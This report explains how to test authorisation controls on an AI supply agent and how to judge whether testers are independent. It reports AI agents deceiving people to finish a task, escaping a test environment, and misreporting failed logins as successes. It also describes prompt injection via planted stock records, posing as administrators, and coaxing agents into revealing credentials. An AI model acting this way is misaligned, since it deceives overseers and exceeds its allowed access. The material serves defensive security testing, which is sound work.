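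AI red-teaming has a different history from penetration testing and usually a different target. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, includes harmful or discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among those flaws. The term is used so loosely that *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns regulators against using it for AI testing in general. An official who reads that a vendor has "red-teamed" the supply agent should find out whether the team attacked the transfer software or only talked to the model.

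Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current red teaming concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems around them. They want teams to examine the whole system as well, from the decision to use AI through to the system's retirement. This is much broader than a penetration test because it includes questioning whether the task needs AI at all.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. Published papers may not reflect what working teams do, and the field has changed since the review. Still, a team that tests only the AI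 or only the conventional software could miss an attack on the supply agent, which could start with text in a stock record and then exploit a faulty check in the transfer service.

Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of team to merge because attackers take the easiest route, whichever component it runs through. This is their reply to the view that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own testing institutions. They also point out that secure components can be insecure in combination, and that proper controls can make a system secure even when its components are not. The supply agent's design depends on such controls, since many weaknesses in models have no known fix.

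| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unit test | Does this piece of code give the result its developer expects? |
| Integration test | Do the parts work together as the developers specified? |
| Vulnerability scan | Does the system contain weaknesses that are already known? |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker get past this system's controls, within agreed limits? |
| Red-team exercise | Can an adversary achieve a goal against the organisation, and will its staff notice? |
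| AI red-teaming | Can someone make the AI system behave harmfully or unexpectedly? |

### Three failures in a system that passed

The brigade's security plan lets each requester move up to $10,000 worth of goods a day without approval. The developers read this as a limit on each transfer. When a clerk asks for $12,000 worth of radio batteries, the agent finds them in three depots and submits three transfers of $4,000. The software checks each transfer separately and lets all three through, so no officer sees them. The unit tests pass because the developers wrote both the tests and the code from the same misreading.

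If the plan had set a limit per transfer, the split would have broken no rule, and the tester would have reported it separately from the authorisation failures.

The repair is to keep a running total. If T is the value the requester has already moved that day without approval, v the value of the new transfer and L the limit, the software should allow the transfer without approval only when

T + v ≤ L.

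The first two transfers bring T to $8,000. The third would bring it to $12,000, so the software holds it. Even this check can fail if two transfers arrive together. If T is $4,000 and two sub-agents each submit a $5,000 transfer at the same moment, both checks read the old total, calculate $9,000 and allow the transfer, and T ends at $14,000. The software must therefore check and update the total in one indivisible step.

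The agent can also move stock for a unit that the requester has no right to act for. For example, a clerk in the 1st Battalion asks for a $3,000 transfer on behalf of the 2nd Battalion. The transfer tool checks only whether the agent has the right to submit it. The agent serves the whole brigade, so the transfer goes ahead. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the agent has a right that the clerk lacks. The integration tests could not reveal the fault because every scripted user made requests for their own unit, so checking the agent's rights gave the same result as checking the requester's.

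Approvals can also fail if a request changes after an officer approves it. For example, an officer approves the transfer of one generator for $12,000, but the quantity changes to four before the agent submits the request. The cause might be a dishonest clerk, planted text, or the model recalculating the unit's needs after rereading the stock records. The software looks up the request number, finds an approval and transfers $48,000 worth of generators, $36,000 more than the officer approved. The integration test missed this because it changed nothing between the approval and the transfer. To prevent it, the software has to store the item, quantity, unit and value that the officer saw, compare them with the call it is about to run, and cancel the approval after one use.

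The faults can also combine. If the request can change after approval and the tool checks only the agent's rights, a clerk can get approval for one generator for her own battalion and end up with four on another battalion's account.

### Counting the cases

Four roles, three tools and two value bands (up to $10,000 and above it) give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cases. The developers can test every one, including those where the value makes no difference, such as an auditor looking up an expensive item.

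An agent makes calls in sequence, however, and an earlier call can change what a later one should be allowed to do. If each of ten calls can be any of the 24 cases, the number of sequences is

24¹⁰ = 63,403,380,965,376, or about 6.3 × 10¹³.

At a thousand sequences a second, testing them all would take about 2,000 years. A million random sequences would cover one in 63 million.

If the same person makes all ten requests, the role stays fixed, leaving six cases per call and 4 × 6¹⁰ sequences, or about 240 million. At the same speed, the developers could test those in under three days, but they would hardly need to test them all. If each small transfer is worth $4,000, about 22 per cent of random sequences from one clerk contain at least three of them, enough to break the daily limit, so random testing would produce the split transfers almost at once. The developers would still not notice,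 because they judge each call separately and each call gives the result they expect.

Testing all of these sequences would still not reveal the transfer for another unit, because the 24 cases do not record which unit the transfer is for. Adding that distinction doubles the cases to 48 and multiplies the number of ten-call sequences by 2¹⁰, to about 6.5 × 10¹⁶. Distinguishing exact amounts, the timing of calls and changes after approval would add far more. A developer therefore has to choose which distinctions to test, and an attacker can use any that the developer left out.

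An attacker can search this space deliberately instead of sampling it. She starts with the result she wants, such as $12,000 worth of batteries with no officer involved, and works backwards to what the software would have to miss. If it refuses a transfer of $12,000 but allows one of $9,000, she learns that the amount matters and can try splitting the transfer. Random sampling can estimate how often a fault would arise by accident, but that rate is little help in predicting whether an attacker would find it, because the first sequence she tries may be one that would occur once in a billion ordinary sessions.

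### The argument and the case for automation

The argument for a separate penetration test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers test the behaviour they specified.
2. Attackers look for behaviour that nobody specified.
3. Passing the developers' tests therefore does not settle whether an attack will succeed.

The first premise holds because a test needs an expected result, and developers take that result from their understanding of the specification. Good developers also test forbidden actions, such as an auditor trying to submit a transfer, but they can test only the actions someone has thought of. The second premise is not true of all attackers, since many use well-known weaknesses or plain errors in behaviour that the developers did specify, but the argument needs only some attackers to look beyond these. The conclusion allows that the supply agent may be secure and that a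 penetration test may miss a fault.

A developer could object that all this shows only that the tests were poor, and could point to better methods. In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that must always hold, and software generates thousands of sequences to look for one that breaks it. Fuzzing feeds a program many odd or malformed inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a policy obeys a rule for every possible input. Any of these might cost less than a team of attackers, and the developer can rerun them after every change.

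The objection is right about the split transfers. Once someone has written down that a requester's unapproved daily total must never exceed $10,000, a property-based test would find a violation within seconds. A proof that the repaired policy works takes a few lines. The total T starts the day at zero, which is within the limit. The policy allows a transfer of v without approval only if T + v is also within the limit, so no single transfer can take the total over it. By induction, the total stays within the limit after any number of transfers, provided they run one at a time, so the proof doesn't have to list the 63 trillion sequences.

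But someone has to state the right rule. Developers who misread the limit could have validly proved that no single transfer above $10,000 goes through without approval, when they needed to prove a different property.

A proof about the policy also leaves out the software around it. The brigade's policy may correctly require the requester's unit to match the unit on the transfer, but if the transfer tool passes the agent's identity to the policy instead of the clerk's, the policy applies that rule to the wrong principal. The policy may also correctly require an approval while another component supplies an old one. Verifying the whole deployed system, including its databases, credentials and network routes, would close these gaps, but it takes far more work than verifying a policy, and few projects attempt it.

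Fuzzing covers less than penetration testing. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) point out in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that existing fuzzers and scanners look for software defects and known patterns of weakness. An attack on an agent may need several steps, from planting text to getting past a confirmation rule, and each step may depend on what the model did before. They consider generating such attacks automatically to be an open research problem.

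The objection still has merit, because two of the supply agent's failures violate properties that any developer could take from a published list: an action must stay within the requester's rights, and an approval covers only the exact action approved. An owner should have the developers write automated tests for all such properties before paying penetration testers to find out which are missing. The testers can then spend their limited time on unwritten rules and the connections between components. The developers should turn whatever the testers find into new automated tests, so that the same faults do not return with the next update.

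### Penetration as the violation of an objective

Penetration testers have traditionally shown success by obtaining something they should not have, such as a password, a restricted file or control of a server. An attacker may not need any of these to misuse an agent. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed that testers also count it as a penetration when an adversary can feasibly cause AI-driven behaviour that violates one of the system's operational objectives. Testers must state the adversary's capabilities and access in advance.

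Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker has no credentials, but can place text in a web page or log entry that the assistant will later read. Without breaking into any system, the attacker can use this text to make the assistant downgrade a serious incident, so that no analyst looks at it in time. To test for this, Allahbakhsh and colleagues would first run the alert without the planted text, to confirm that the assistant escalates it correctly. They would then repeat the run several times with the text in place, recording the model version, tool calls and outcome each time, because the same input may not always produce the same behaviour.

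The testers start from the objective and identify which of the agent's behaviours affect it. They then find where an adversary could influence those behaviours, and define what will count as failure before running any tests. The result falls into one of five classes, which can be illustrated with the supply agent.

| Outcome | What it would mean for the supply agent |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Text planted in a stock record repeatedly leads the agent to move $12,000 worth of stock without approval |
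| Conditional penetration | The same happens, but only under certain settings or permissions |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The text leads the model to propose the transfer, and the software holds it |
| Non-security model failure | The model misreads a part number and orders the wrong boots, with no way for an adversary to cause it |
| No observed penetration | None of the tested scenarios moves stock without approval |

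The distinction between susceptibility and penetration is especially useful to an accrediting official. A report that someone "fooled the model" could describe susceptibility, where the authorisation control still worked, or penetration, where it failed.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no experiments on their conceptual proposal, so there is no evidence yet that two teams would classify the same result the same way. Agreement depends heavily on how the owner words the objective. Testers and developers can easily check whether a result violates "No requester moves more than $10,000 a day without approval", but they would disagree about whether shipments satisfy "supplies reach the units that need them". Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are hard to specify because they depend on the setting and partly on value judgements.

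The criterion also covers more than authorisation. If planted text makes the agent send a battalion tents it does not need, within all the limits, the transfer may violate an objective without breaking any access rule. The clerk, by contrast, can obtain another unit's stock without manipulating the model. She makes a plain request, and the model passes it accurately to a tool that checks the wrong person's rights. This also violates an objective, but engineers can't fix it without knowing which check failed.

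### What NVIDIA's testers found

Evidence from actual tests shows that attackers often need much less ingenuity than the supply agent's failures suggest. The chip company NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI systems, and over six months it assessed several agents, ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the weaknesses that recurred in those the team could exploit:

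- The agent had no access control of its own, so people could use it who should not have been able to.
- Its tools allowed it to run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and other secrets in plain text.

Missing access control was the most common flaw. The team found agents that held individual users' credentials but answered anyone with access to the internal network. One remedy NVIDIA recommends is to match an agent's permissions to those of the user who invokes it, which would also have stopped the supply agent from making a transfer for another unit.

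Many developers had relied on instructions telling the model to avoid risky actions, sometimes with a second model to review its behaviour. The testers regularly got past both. They posed as administrators, led the agent in small steps towards something it would have refused if asked directly, or hid a harmful action inside a routine task. Controls outside the model worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test, and restrictions on outgoing connections slowed the testers down. Those restrictions were not enough on their own, because when they blocked the direct route, the testers could often still get the agent to reveal its credentials in the chat.

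NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how often each weakness appeared. Most of the agents were of one kind, connected to a chat service, and the remedies NVIDIA recommends include its own sandbox product. Its list of weaknesses is therefore better evidence of what to check first than of how common these faults are in defence systems.

Open access and plain-text passwords also complicate the argument about unspecified behaviour, because a competent reviewer could find either by inspecting the configuration, without attacking anything. The developers' tests would probably still miss them, because those tests examine what the agent's code does with a request, while these weaknesses lie in who can send one and what surrounds the code. Suppose the supply agent's own checks are now perfect, but its password for the stock database sits in a file it can read. Anyone who gets the agent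 to disclose the password can log in to the database directly and move as much stock as the account allows. The daily limit, the unit check and the officer's approval will not apply unless the database itself enforces them.

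## What makes a testing team independent

The supply agent's developers could have found the plain-text password by reading the configuration. An accrediting official also needs to know whether the developers would look for it, and whether they would report it a week before the delivery date. The usual answer is to have someone else test the agent, but people call very different arrangements "independent".

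### NIST's definition

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the SP 800-53 catalogue, defines independence as impartiality. Under CA-8(1), penetration testers must have no actual or perceived conflict of interest in the development, operation or management of the system they attack. Including perceived conflicts makes the requirement stricter. An official who learned that a tester was married to the vendor's project manager would have reason to doubt the report, even though the tester might be fair.

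CA-8(1) refers to CA-2(1), which covers assessors in general and sets conditions for impartiality. Assessors do not assess their own work or advocate for the organisation that hires them. They have no mutual or conflicting interest with the organisation where they do the assessment, and they do not act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve. Read literally, the last condition would exclude every in-house team, but the same passage allows assessors from elsewhere in the organisation. The two statements are consistent if "organisation" in the condition means the unit that owns the system, in which case one army unit could test another's agent.

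NIST leaves the accrediting official to decide how much independence is enough, based on the system's category and the risk. The official also judges whether hired testers are independent enough, for example because the system owner had no direct part in the contract. If an organisation is so small that the testers have to come from the owner's chain of command, as might happen in a field unit that builds its own tools, NIST accepts a review of the results by independent experts instead. Those experts will find it harder to notice an attack that nobody tried than a claim that the evidence does not support.

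Control SA-11, by contrast, requires developers to test their own work. They must plan the tests, run them, keep evidence and correct the flaws they find. An enhancement, SA-11(5), requires the developer to carry out penetration testing. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim that its agent has passed a penetration test under SP 800-53 when its own staff did the testing. Another enhancement, SA-11(3), requires an independent party to verify that the developer followed its plan and that the evidence is sound, but that party need not attack the agent itself. An official should therefore find out which of these controls a vendor's claim refers to.

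### Five questions about a tester

A conflict of interest can be hard to see, but the arrangements that create one are usually written down. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how the leading AI companies largely control outside evaluations of their products: what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in seeing such work expand. Their description still suggests what an official should ask about anyone who offers to test a defence agent:

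- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope?
- Who lets the testers see the code, and how much of it?
- Who writes the report?
- Who can suppress it?

Suppose a commercial vendor built the brigade's supply agent, and four candidates offer to attack its authorisation controls. The table gives plausible answers for each candidate.

| Tester | Pays | Sets the scope | Access to the code | Writes the report | Could suppress it |
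|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague of the developers, from another team | The vendor | The vendor | Full | The colleague | The vendor's managers |
| The army's own red team | The army | The army | Whatever the contract obliges the vendor to hand over | The red team | A commander over both the team and the brigade |
| A contractor the vendor hired | The vendor | The vendor | Whatever the vendor chooses | The contractor | The vendor, if the contract allows it |
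| The company that supplied the model | The vendor or the company itself | The two companies | Full for the model, by agreement for the rest | The company | Either company |

A vendor employee who tests an agent her colleagues built is not assessing her own work. She also knows the vendor's software well, so she will probably find faults quickly and cheaply. But her employer is selling the agent, which is a conflict of interest however honest she is. The vendor should have her test the agent before the independent test, not instead of it.

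DoD treats its own red teams as independent of its suppliers. In its cloud cybersecurity policy, DoD (2025) wants every cloud service contract to include independent testing that simulates a real threat, by a certified and accredited DoD Cyber Red Team. The accrediting official is accountable for this. ExecutiveGov describes these teams as multidisciplinary groups authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on a chosen mission. A DoD instruction sets out the teams' authorities and provides for checks on their skills. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024), the instruction closed known gaps in how the department governed them.

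The vendor has no influence over a military red team, but the army might. If the general who commands the team has also promised to field the agent by spring, the team has a conflict of interest over the management of the system, even if nobody in it has ever met the vendor. An official should assess the team's skill separately from its independence. Sinha and colleagues point to a gap between cyber and AI red teams, so the official should ask whether this team has ever exploited an AI component.

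A hired contractor's independence depends mostly on its contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes rules for auditing the leading AI companies, rules out payment that depends on the result. Even with a fixed fee, the contractor still hopes for more work from the same client. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. They model this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. A firm that sells repairs could profit by exaggerating faults, and later by overlooking faults in its own repairs. A contractor is much more independent if the army pays it, sets the scope and receives the report directly.

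The company that supplied the model is a less obvious case. It did not write the software that checks transfers, so attacking those checks would not mean assessing its own work. But it earns money once the agent is in service, and it has a stake in how the report explains a failure. If planted text led the model to propose a transfer above the limit and the software let it through, the model company and the vendor would each prefer the report to focus on the other's part in the failure.

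A vendor could suppress a finding without hiding the whole report, by asking for the finding to be reworded or classifying it as commercially sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving editorial control with the evaluators and giving the company only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would then state whether the removals affect their conclusions. Publication matters less in accreditation, where the equivalent safeguard would be to send the full report to the official at the same time as to the owner and the vendor. Kalkar and colleagues add that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding. Otherwise, a vendor could hand over too little for the testers to find anything and present the result as a pass.

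### Why separation might find more

Statisticians use "independent" in another sense, which NIST's definition does not cover. Two testers' errors are independent if one tester's missing a fault makes it no more likely that the other will miss it. Suppose the developers' tests and a second team's tests each miss a given fault with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

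p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two teams each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a fault and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the figure rises to 19.5 per cent. If they have identical blind spots, it is 30 per cent and the second team adds nothing. These values are invented, but they show why an impartial team can still be of little use if it tends to miss the same faults as the first.

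The supply agent's developers misread a daily limit as a limit on each transfer. A colleague who asked them what the limit meant would probably repeat the mistake, while an outsider who read the brigade's security plan would have a better chance of noticing it. But outsiders can share the developers' assumptions too. Kalkar and colleagues point out that qualified AI evaluators are few, overlap heavily with AI developers' staff and contractors, and often move in the same social circles and think alike about risk. They warn of an ideological "monoculture".

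Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, offer some evidence on how much testers overlap. They had ten security professionals attack a university network of about 8,000 machines for up to ten hours each. Together the ten found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but nobody found more than 13, and most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. A second tester therefore added a great deal, though on such a large network the testers may have differed mainly in where they looked.

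Neither this experiment nor the best-known outside test of an AI company measures how much more an independent team finds than an in-house one. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 an evaluator from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own staff might have found them too if they had spent three weeks looking. A fair comparison would give an in-house team and an outside team the same access and time to test the same agent, with the same planted faults. Without such figures, an official has to rely more on the reasons for separation than on its measured benefit.

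Independence matters partly because of incentives. A developer with a deadline has something to lose from each fault, which can affect even honest work. Kalkar and colleagues draw on research in forensic science, where unintended biases can influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. A developer who believes the approval check works may stop after two failed attacks on it, while an outsider whose job is to break it has less reason to stop.

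Credibility is the other reason, because the official cannot repeat the test and has to decide how far to believe a clean report. Suppose the official thinks it equally likely that the agent has a serious authorisation fault and that it has none. The testers find such a fault 70 per cent of the time when it exists, and never report one that does not. If they always report what they find, the probability of a fault after a clean report is

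(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23 per cent.

If the vendor's managers suppress half the findings, a faulty agent gets a clean report 65 per cent of the time, and the probability that an agent with a clean report is faulty rises to about 39 per cent. The official will seldom know how much the managers suppress. A fault that the vendor's own staff report is easier to believe, since they have no reason to invent it. An official can therefore readily accept in-house findings while giving little weight to a clean in-house report.

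### Outsiders who do not know the system

Developers can fairly object that outsiders start out knowing little about the system. Lin and colleagues report that most penetration tests last one to two weeks. An outside team could spend much of that time learning how the brigade orders its stock, while the developers may already suspect which check is weakest.

Much of this disadvantage comes from restricted access, which the official can change. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who can access their models and in what form, and that many rigorous audits require more than testing a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. NIST's standard method, by contrast, starts from full knowledge of the system.

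Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work in the company's offices with the access of an employee doing similar work, and the company to give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. They describe a later investigation in which the evaluators lacked that level of access. In mid-2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining an incident in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

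The army may also not hold the material its testers need. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on the company that had built its system to answer the state auditor's requests for data. The agency failed to supply complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. If the brigade's contract does not cover source code, its red team may be in the same position as the auditor. This should be corrected before anyone signs the contract.

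Testers can also work alongside the developers and the network's defenders, who can explain the system and tell them at once whether an attack left a trace. This saves time but may make the testers less independent. Kalkar and colleagues see a danger in evaluators who work inside AI companies on the companies' terms, while Charnock and colleagues think a prior agreement on access, independence and legal protection can make such work credible. Which view is right depends largely on who can dictate the terms. AI companies invite their evaluators in and could stop doing so, whereas an army buying an agent can make access for its chosen testers a condition of the purchase.

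### Scarce testers and secret systems

A team needs to understand conventional software, language models and the agent's military task, and on a classified network every member also needs a security clearance. These requirements limit who can do the testing, and strict conflict-of-interest rules limit it further. Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone from evaluating a company in which they or a close relative directly hold shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* would apply that ban only to lead auditors and have the others disclose their holdings, because so many experts own shares in AI companies that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. The looser rule seems reasonable for a large team, but in a team of two, someone with shares in the company may do half the testing.

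The accrediting official may vary the level of independence with the risk, so an organisation can save its scarcest testers for agents that could do serious harm. An agent that drafts award submissions may need only an in-house test with an outside review. Experienced testers are not always good ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic laboratories, which use prepared cases to test their staff's proficiency and sometimes mix these into routine work so that the staff don't know which cases are tests. A defence organisation could plant a known authorisation fault in a copy of an agent and see whether a team finds it.

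Secrecy limits who may examine a defence system. Charnock and colleagues propose vetting evaluators, supervising them on site and restricting what they take away, and they argue that working on site allows stronger physical security than remote access. Kalkar and colleagues want the protections to match the sensitivity of the material, and they do not want the assessed company to use confidentiality as a reason to withhold evidence. Neither proposal increases the number of cleared evaluators. For the supply agent, a team without clearances could attack an unclassified copy of the transfer software filled with invented stock records, and a smaller cleared team could then examine the real installation. The first team's findings might not hold there, because account rights, network routes and the list of units may differ.

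Automation might relieve the shortage. The Pentagon has asked industry for information on automating its zero-trust assessments, which check that a network doesn't trust users or devices just because they are inside it.

### AI agents as testers

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the university network. One was their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs sub-agents and a separate component checks their findings before submission. The better of its two configurations submitted 11 vulnerabilities, 9 of them valid, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues also devised the scoring, which rewards technically complex attacks. But the result does not depend much on that, because the same configuration would have come third on the number of valid findings alone.

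The claimed saving is less well supported. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the weaker configuration, which came seventh and had only 6 valid findings out of 11. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the use of the models, not the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, or the university IT staff member who monitored the network.

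Some of the mistakes would matter in a test of authorisation. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had rejected them and returned it to the login page. An agent that cannot tell a refusal from a success will report authorisation failures that never happened, so a person has to confirm each one. ARTEMIS also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, partly because it struggled with graphical interfaces. Yet it broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers would not open its page. People and agents missed different things, which is a good reason to use them together.

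ARTEMIS's misses also support giving testers full access. The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It then found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it had mainly lacked knowledge of what to look for.

These results come from mid-2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI paid for part of the work. The IT staff knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The target was also a conventional network, and finding an outdated server takes different skills from noticing that three permitted transfers together break a daily limit.

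A testing agent also reads whatever its target sends it. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source testing agents, each on its strongest security settings. They assumed an attacker who controlled the target and knew nothing about the tester. Such an attacker could take over the human operator's computer with 10 of the 12 agents, in most cases by deceiving the agent and then escaping from its isolated environment. The attack succeeded with several of the strongest models then available.

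Pasquini and colleagues work at Cracken, a security company, and have released a defensive tool based on the same techniques, so they benefit from attention to the problem. Their finding is still a problem for accreditation, because an intruder already inside the brigade's network could use a test to alter the results or to reach the red team's own machine, which may hold a list of every weakness found so far. The rules on conflicts of interest guard against a vendor's influence over the testers, but not against a target that manipulates an automated tester through its replies. Pasquini and colleagues propose assuming that the tester's model will behave maliciously and limiting what it can reach, which is also the reasoning behind the target's authorisation controls.

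### A tester built on the target's model

The army's red team might use a testing agent that runs on the same model as the supply agent. Under NIST's definition, this need not be a conflict of interest, because the red team can pay for access to the model like any other customer and have no stake in whether the supply agent passes.

Shared errors are the greater worry. Suppose the vendor's developers used the model to write the transfer software and its tests, and the model misread the daily limit. A tester running on the same model and reading the same plan may well repeat the misreading and accept the split transfers as correct. Neither Lin et al. nor Pasquini et al. paired a tester with a target built on the same model, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

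The name of the model is a poor guide to whether a testing team is independent. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several testing systems. It came seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex and last of the 15 ranked entrants in CyAgent. In a fourth system, it refused the task and found nothing. The software around a model evidently changes what the model finds, so two agents with the same model can miss different flaws. But the attack by Pasquini and colleagues worked on models from competing companies, so a red team that switches to another supplier may keep some of the same weaknesses.

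The target's own model is useful as an extra tester because it may be good at predicting which planted text will mislead the supply agent, and an attacker can rent it too. It is a poor choice as the only tester, because nobody would know which faults it shares with the target.

A red team's AI tools may also refuse to carry out some attacks. Two of the agents in the university experiment refused the work outright, although ARTEMIS got the same underlying models to do it. A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain attacks has in effect set part of the test's scope, and the agent being tested may contain that supplier's own product. The red team should therefore record which model each tool used and which attacks that model refused, and have a person carry out those attacks.

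## How such a test is planned and run

Once the brigade has a team it trusts, the team and the system owner must agree on what to attack, where to start and what limits to observe. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, divides such an exercise into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. For authorisation controls, preparation needs the most care, because a team that draws the boundary wrongly or imitates the wrong kind of attacker can report no faults in a control it never attacked.

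### The system boundary

The system boundary defines everything the team will examine. The team can draw it for the supply agent by tracing one transfer from a clerk's request to the changed stock record and including every component that could alter the result. The boundary will include the model, the software that runs its calls, the three tools, the register of users, the credential service, the record of approvals and the logs.

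The stock database may belong to a higher headquarters, which might not want it tested. If the team leaves it out, the test will not show whether the database accepts anything that arrives with the agent's password. The owner should then list this gap as an assumption, for example "the database refuses transfers that the agent's software has not approved", so that the accrediting official can see what the results depend on.

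The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to check the list. It places controls at every stage of an agent's work: filters on what it reads, verification of its plans, permission gates on its actions, diagnostics on the outcomes, and tamper-evident logs throughout. Testers should record which of these stopped an attack. If a filter removes planted text before the model reads it, the permission gate never receives a call, so the run is no evidence that the gate works.

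### Four attackers

The threat model describes who the attackers are and what they can do at the start. Their starting access is more useful here than their motive, because software can check which account someone is using but can't check what they intend.

An outside attacker has no account but controls some text that the agent will read, such as a supplier's delivery note that may end up in a stock record. When a clerk asks about that stock, the note enters the agent's context, and any call it causes runs in the clerk's session with the clerk's rights. Simulating this attacker tests the limits on a single session, the approval step and the software's record of where each instruction came from.

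A low-privilege user has a valid account and few rights. For example, an auditor who may look up stock but not move it can ask for a transfer without having to deceive the model. Her request tests whether the software applies her rights or the agent's. She can also test whether the software keeps her session separate from other people's, and whether her access ends when someone withdraws it.

A compromised tool or sub-agent is already past some of the checks. It receives credentials, returns results that the agent may trust, and may have its own network route to the database. Testers starting from this position test how well rights are narrowed at each hand-over, how well services check one another, and how well the logs are protected.

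The agent's own model can also behave badly without an attacker, either because of a flaw in its training or because it pursues its task by means nobody intended. It can propose any call, in any order, and write persuasive text for the person who approves the calls. Including this threat in the test shows whether every call is checked and whether the software relies on the model's output for information such as the requester's name. In July 2026, agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive real people to finish a task, though nobody had told them to, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

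A real attacker may hold more than one of these positions, such as a clerk who can also edit stock records. It is still better for testers to start with one position at a time, so that they know which control failed.

### Starting from a compromised model

Testers can avoid spending time misleading a model by replacing it with a script that emits forbidden calls. They leave everything after the model as it would be in service, so they only have to find out whether the controls block the calls. Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain in this way.

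Let m be the probability that an attack leads the model to propose a forbidden call, and c the probability that the software then lets the call run. The whole attack succeeds with probability

m × c.

Suppose the model is misled in only 2% of attempts (m = 0.02) and the authorisation check is missing, so nothing blocks the forbidden action (c = 1). The attack fails 98 times in 100, and the agent looks secure. A script that always requests the forbidden action in the model's place sets m to 1 and exposes the missing check on the first attempt. Developers can also reproduce the failure exactly. The result can remain valid after the vendor installs a new model, because that changes m but leaves c the same as long as the software, rules and permissions don't change.

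The authorisation controls exist for cases where the model proposes something it should not, so testers have to create those cases. Real attackers may not have the testers' complete control over the model, so a scripted failure does not show how likely an attack is.

The script must send its calls to the same code that would receive the model's, and the session must supply the requester's identity, as it does in service. If testers instead log in to the database with the agent's password, they learn whether someone can bypass the authorisation check, which is a useful but separate finding that needs a different fix.

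End-to-end testing leaves the real model in place and starts where the attacker would. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme that needs only a basic description of the agent. Software generates 120 attack scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk, including access control, and runs them through the agent's ordinary interface. A second model scores each result against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, and people review any that score above 0.6.

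This is quick and needs no access to the code, but the scoring suits a broad survey of risk better than a test of authorisation. One breach among five criteria scores 0.2, which is too low to trigger a review, even though a single forbidden transfer shows that a control has failed. Kumar and colleagues also replace scenarios that draw no worrying response from a baseline agent. That could remove the clerk's plain request for another battalion's stock, since nothing in its wording looks wrong.

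An end-to-end test can still find problems that a script would miss. The model may combine permitted calls in a way that no tester thought of, or its explanation on the approval screen may persuade officers to approve transfers they would otherwise reject. The test also gives some idea of m, which helps the owner decide how urgently to repair a fault. However, a well-behaved model can hide a broken check, and when an attack fails, the testers may not know what stopped it.

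Some tools test even less of the system. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for attacking AI models, does not natively model authorisation or run an agent's tools. Any roles and permissions in its tests are simulated, so it can show that a model agrees to a transfer it should refuse, but not whether the transfer would go through. Even if a vendor reports thousands of such tests, they provide evidence only about m, not c.

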